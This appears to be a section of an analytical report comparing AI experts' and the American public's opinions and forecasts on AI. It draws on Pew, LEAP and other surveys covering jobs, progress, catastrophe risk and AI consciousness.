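AI experts are the last of the four possible sources of belief. People could follow experts in two ways, which writers often confuse. The public could hold the same view as experts on average, or it could be divided over the same questions.

Groups with the same average estimate can hold very different opinions. If every expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while nine in ten members of the public said 0% and the rest said 100%, both groups would average 10%, but only the experts would agree with one another. Even if the average and the spread of opinion both matched, that wouldn't prove the public had listened to experts, because both groups might have drawn the same lesson from the same chatbots. A shift in public opinion after experts change their views, or after people learn what experts think, would be better evidence of influence.

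### Who counts as an expert

Giancarlo Pasquini of Pew says in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that there is "no definitive source of who is an AI expert". Each research team therefore draws up its own list, and the choice of who is on it strongly affects the results.

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 people who lived in the United States and worked on AI. They found them through lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from engineering to ethics. Nobody knows the makeup of the whole profession, so the researchers couldn't weight the answers, which describe only the people who replied.

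The results depend on who is on such a list. Among these experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Answers also differed by employer. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

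The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, chose differently for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 members who answer questions every month. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy researchers, who make up about a third. The institute also asks members of the public and "superforecasters" the same questions. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in an earlier forecasting tournament.

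Surveys of volunteers can show more alarm. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a self-selected group, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to match people at most work would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI characterises them as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. A journalist could accurately write that experts fear extinction by quoting this group, or that experts are optimistic by quoting Pew's. The same person could fit both descriptions by thinking that AI will probably do good but has a one-in-nine chance of causing disaster.

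*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* compared its 330 Americans with the 100 people whom *Time* magazine named as the most influential in AI in 2023, of whom 43 were chief executives or founders. It concludes that the public fears AI getting out of control while the influencers emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. The comparison is weak because nobody asked the influencers what they feared. Three of the researchers picked out hopes and fears from interviews that journalists had tailored to each person's achievements, so a lawmaker on the list would naturally have talked about laws. The interviews also can't show whether the influencers meant to deflect attention. And the public in this study mentioned job losses far more often than control of AI.

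The study's comparisons within the influencer group are more useful for deciding whom to count as an expert. Among the influencers, academics, younger people and non-billionaires had views closer to the public's. But women and people of colour in the group did not match their counterparts in the public particularly well, so a more diverse list of experts would not necessarily give a better idea of what ordinary people think.

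### Pew's paired surveys

Pew's 2024 surveys are still the main comparison of AI experts with the public. Pew questioned 5,410 American adults in August and the experts between August and October, and published the results of both in April 2025. The table combines figures from McClain and colleagues with others that Stanford HAI took from the same surveys.

| Answer (over the next 20 years, unless it is about present worries) | Experts | Public |
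|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
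| Worry more that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |

In these surveys, the public and AI experts had similar views on inaccurate information and regulation, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. Few people in either group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections, but the rest may include people who expected no effect. Experts were three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect on personal relationships. These results differ slightly from Stanford HAI's summary, which says the two groups disagree on nearly everything except that AI will hurt elections and personal relationships.

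The 50-point gap on jobs is also easy to misread, because it concerns how people do their jobs, not how many jobs there will be. Among experts, 73% expected a positive effect on how people work and 39% expected fewer jobs, so at least 12% expected both, assuming that everyone answered both questions. An expert whose software takes over the dull parts of her work can easily give both answers, but a cashier may not see the distinction between changes to the work and the loss of jobs.

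The public's greater uncertainty doesn't explain the difference. Asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 24% of the public said benefit, 43% said harm and a third weren't sure, while 76% of experts said benefit and 15% said harm. Among people who took a side, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected to benefit, a gap of 48 points. The groups are 39 points apart on AI's effect on the country (56% of experts against 17% of the public), and the shortage of women among the experts accounts for about six of those points. The surveys can't show how much of the rest is due to the experts' income, education and stake in the industry.

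The public was less worried than experts about truck drivers' jobs. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who imagines driverless trucks on the interstate, therefore agrees with most experts but not with most of the public.

### Forecasts of progress

The public mostly expects slower AI progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts from the first three LEAP surveys, held in 2025. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of them, more in 21%, and about the same in 9%. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. They expected driverless cars to provide 20% and 12% of ride-hailing trips, respectively.

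The 68 forecasts make the evidence look broader than it is, because they come from 14 questions. Many of these questions asked for several dates and for low, middle and high estimates. The question on driverless taxis alone produced six forecasts.

The disagreement is also modest, and the two groups' forecasts overlap considerably. Murphy and colleagues report that a randomly chosen expert was "16% more likely" than a randomly chosen member of the public to predict faster progress than chance alone would suggest. This figure is Cliff's delta, the share of expert–public pairs in which the expert gave the higher forecast minus the share in which the member of the public did. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.16 means that the expert expected faster progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public did in 42%.

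Electricity is the subject on which rural Americans stand out most. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts and the public made similar forecasts of how much of the country's electricity AI would use. The median expert expected 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. People who worry about data centres and electricity bills therefore aren't necessarily overestimating how much power AI will use, though the forecasts don't show how much bills would rise.

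### Expecting less progress and more harm

People can expect AI to progress slowly and still have bad results without contradiction, because how fast a technology advances and who gains from it are separate questions. A clerk might expect AI to assist with a tenth of working hours by 2030, and also expect her employer to keep the savings and cut her job. An economist who expects nearly twice as much use might expect wages to rise. The public's answers about truck drivers also fit its forecasts, since people who expect fewer driverless cars should expect fewer drivers to lose work.

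The public was more pessimistic than experts about work and the economy in Pew's surveys, but gave a lower probability of disaster in LEAP's. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median answers of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

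This is also coherent, because experts think disasters are more likely if AI progresses faster. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. People who expect slower progress should therefore expect fewer disasters. An expert can also predict a $100 billion accident and still be optimistic about AI as a whole, since that sum is only about 0.3% of what the American economy produces in a year.

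The gap in general outlook depends on which members of the public are surveyed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The expert figure is close to Pew's 56%, but the public figure is 25 points higher than Pew's 17%. Americans in general had not become that much more hopeful, since only 16% expected a positive effect on society when Pew asked in February 2026. LEAP's public panel consists largely of unusually engaged people who had taken part in earlier studies, and the institute's weighting can't correct for that. Different answer options may also have contributed, though they would have had to change the public's answers a lot and the experts' very little.

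LEAP found much closer agreement between experts and the public on personal relationships than Pew did. In LEAP, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of public respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### Checking a forecast against the Riemann hypothesis

One LEAP question already has something close to an answer. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the institute asked 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved at the time. The median expert forecast was 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040.

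The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, on 20 November 2026. This was more than a year before LEAP's earliest deadline.

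Besides a proof, the question's formal resolution requires the Clay institute to report a solution. If people credit AI with substantial help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". A proof found with Claude probably meets that test. Several forecasters gave low odds for 2027 and 2030 because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, but the question required a report of a solution, not an award.

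The public seems to have done slightly better than the experts on the mathematics question. Stanford HAI reports that the public gave a higher probability for 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute says that all groups "largely predict similarly", so the difference was probably small. Suppose the public's median was 25% (a made-up figure) and the experts' was 20%. The public then gave the proof 1.25 times the probability that the experts did. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better judges should now favour the public by only 56% to 44%. The question also attracts attention now because of how it turned out, and choosing questions that way can make either group look like the better judges.

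A question from spring 2026 favoured the experts. LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert would take. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had already passed the public's year-end forecast by May.

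A single event is a better test of people's reasons than of their probabilities. A forecast of 10% allows for the event, so the proof can't refute it. But one panellist, a mathematician, wrote in 2025 that the AI of the time did not seem able to do such creative work "at all", and others thought that success would require entirely new kinds of AI. The proof counts heavily against the expectation that AI would be unable to solve a Millennium problem for many years. Ordinary people could hardly have judged those technical arguments, and some may have given a higher probability simply because they knew less about how hard the problems are.

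### How experts divide

Experts disagree widely, which average forecasts don't show. On the Millennium question, a quarter of them gave 30% or less for 2040 and a quarter gave 81% or more. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in all such forecasts into how unsure each person was and how much people differed from one another. Differences between people made up 51% of the variation among experts and 63% among the public, so the public disagreed more with each other, relative to their own uncertainty, than experts did.

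The experts' occupations don't explain their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found significant differences in 7.8% of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This gives little support to the idea that economists are sceptics and company staff are enthusiasts, at least on the speed of progress.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary much more from one study to another. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants answer over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if current trends continue. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths,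 more than $100 billion in losses, or other harms.

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were all the same disaster, it would be 10%. The true figure must lie between these, because kinds of risk such as "competitive dynamics" and "dangerous capabilities" overlap. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. That implies about a 15% chance by 2031, even though LEAP counted an event with only 50 deaths. A news report could present either study's result as what experts think, but part of the difference may be statistical. The Delphi study used average estimates, which a few very worried people can raise, while LEAP used medians.

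Reports from inside the companies show a sharper dispute. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees know models that no outside expert has used, and their worry is more recent than any of the surveys above. Pew's figure of 56% positive might be different if Pew repeated its survey now.

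Men are more optimistic than women about AI among both the public and the experts, but the gap is smaller among the public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Public disagreement also somewhat resembles the argument inside AI companies. Quinnipiac's September poll found Americans split between stopping the development of powerful AI for now and only slowing it down.

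Other divisions within the public and among experts either don't match or haven't been compared. Democrats and Republicans differ on how serious the risks are, but the surveys of experts described here don't report results by party. When LEAP's forecasters explained their estimates of catastrophe, they disagreed about whether a smaller accident would prompt governments to act before a much larger one happened. Pollsters hardly ever ask the public that question, and the public may have no view on it. Researchers could test whether the divisions match by asking both groups for their reasons as well as their conclusions, then checking whether the same reasons separate worried from unworried people in each group.

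### AI consciousness

Experts and the public agree most closely on whether AI will ever have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems already had such experiences, 25% that they would by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

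These averages are similar, but that is little evidence that researchers influenced the public. For the 2100 question, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 34 points among researchers and 36 among the public. It would have been 29 if everyone had picked a number between 0 and 100 at random. Answers in both groups were more spread out than random guesses, with many near the extremes, and groups this scattered can easily have similar averages. Few members of the public would also have known what AI researchers think about machine consciousness.

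The groups also differed on what should be done. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, while 17% of researchers agreed and 59% disagreed. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. The public was also more likely than researchers to think that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences (59% against 46%). People can share the experts' forecast and still draw a more cautious conclusion, so a poll that compares only forecasts will miss the disagreement that matters most for policy.

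### Whether people know what experts think

None of these surveys asked people directly whether they think AI experts agree with one another, and none told a random half of its respondents what experts believe. Two asked related questions. In one, Dreksler and colleagues had respondents guess the forecasts that others would give, and both the researchers and the public tended to guess earlier dates than people actually gave. Comparing these guesses with the actual forecasts tests whether respondents know the average forecast, but not whether they know how much forecasters disagree.

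The other near miss is a LEAP question about the state of AI in 2030. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each description at the end of that year. On average, members of the public said that 26% would choose "rapid", and experts said 23%. Murphy and colleagues report these figures as the chance of rapid progress. But a respondent who took the question literally was predicting how experts would split, so an answer of 26% would mean that she expected them to disagree even at the end of 2030. The published figures don't show which way people understood the question.

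There is a little evidence on whether public opinion follows expert opinion. LEAP asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how AI will compare with past technologies by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between experts and the public widened slightly. Nine months may be too short for expert opinion to spread, and there is no sign that the public respondents were shown the experts' answers. But these respondents are an engaged group who answer a survey about AI's future every month. If their views barely changed, experts are unlikely to have had more influence on people who hardly follow the subject.

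Experts can misjudge the public as well. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, writes in Communications of the ACM that a University College London survey found that AI researchers tend to assume people distrust AI because they know little about it. LEAP partly tests this assumption. Murphy and colleagues split their public panel into people who had forecast accurately in earlier studies and people who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. Ignorance can also make people less worried. In a British survey of 3,513 adults, only 18% knew that AI could help to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, a use that matters most to people on low incomes.

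An experiment could test how learning what experts think changes people's views. Researchers would first ask people what share of AI experts they think are optimistic. They would then tell one random group that most of Pew's experts expect AI to do the country good, a second group the Delphi study's odds of catastrophe, a third group both facts, and a fourth group neither. If the third group became less sure of its views but no more worried on average, learning that experts disagree would have an effect that comparing averages would miss. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two groups would take about 1,500 people in each. The experiment would also need enough rural and less educated people to report their results separately, since none of the comparisons with experts described here does so.
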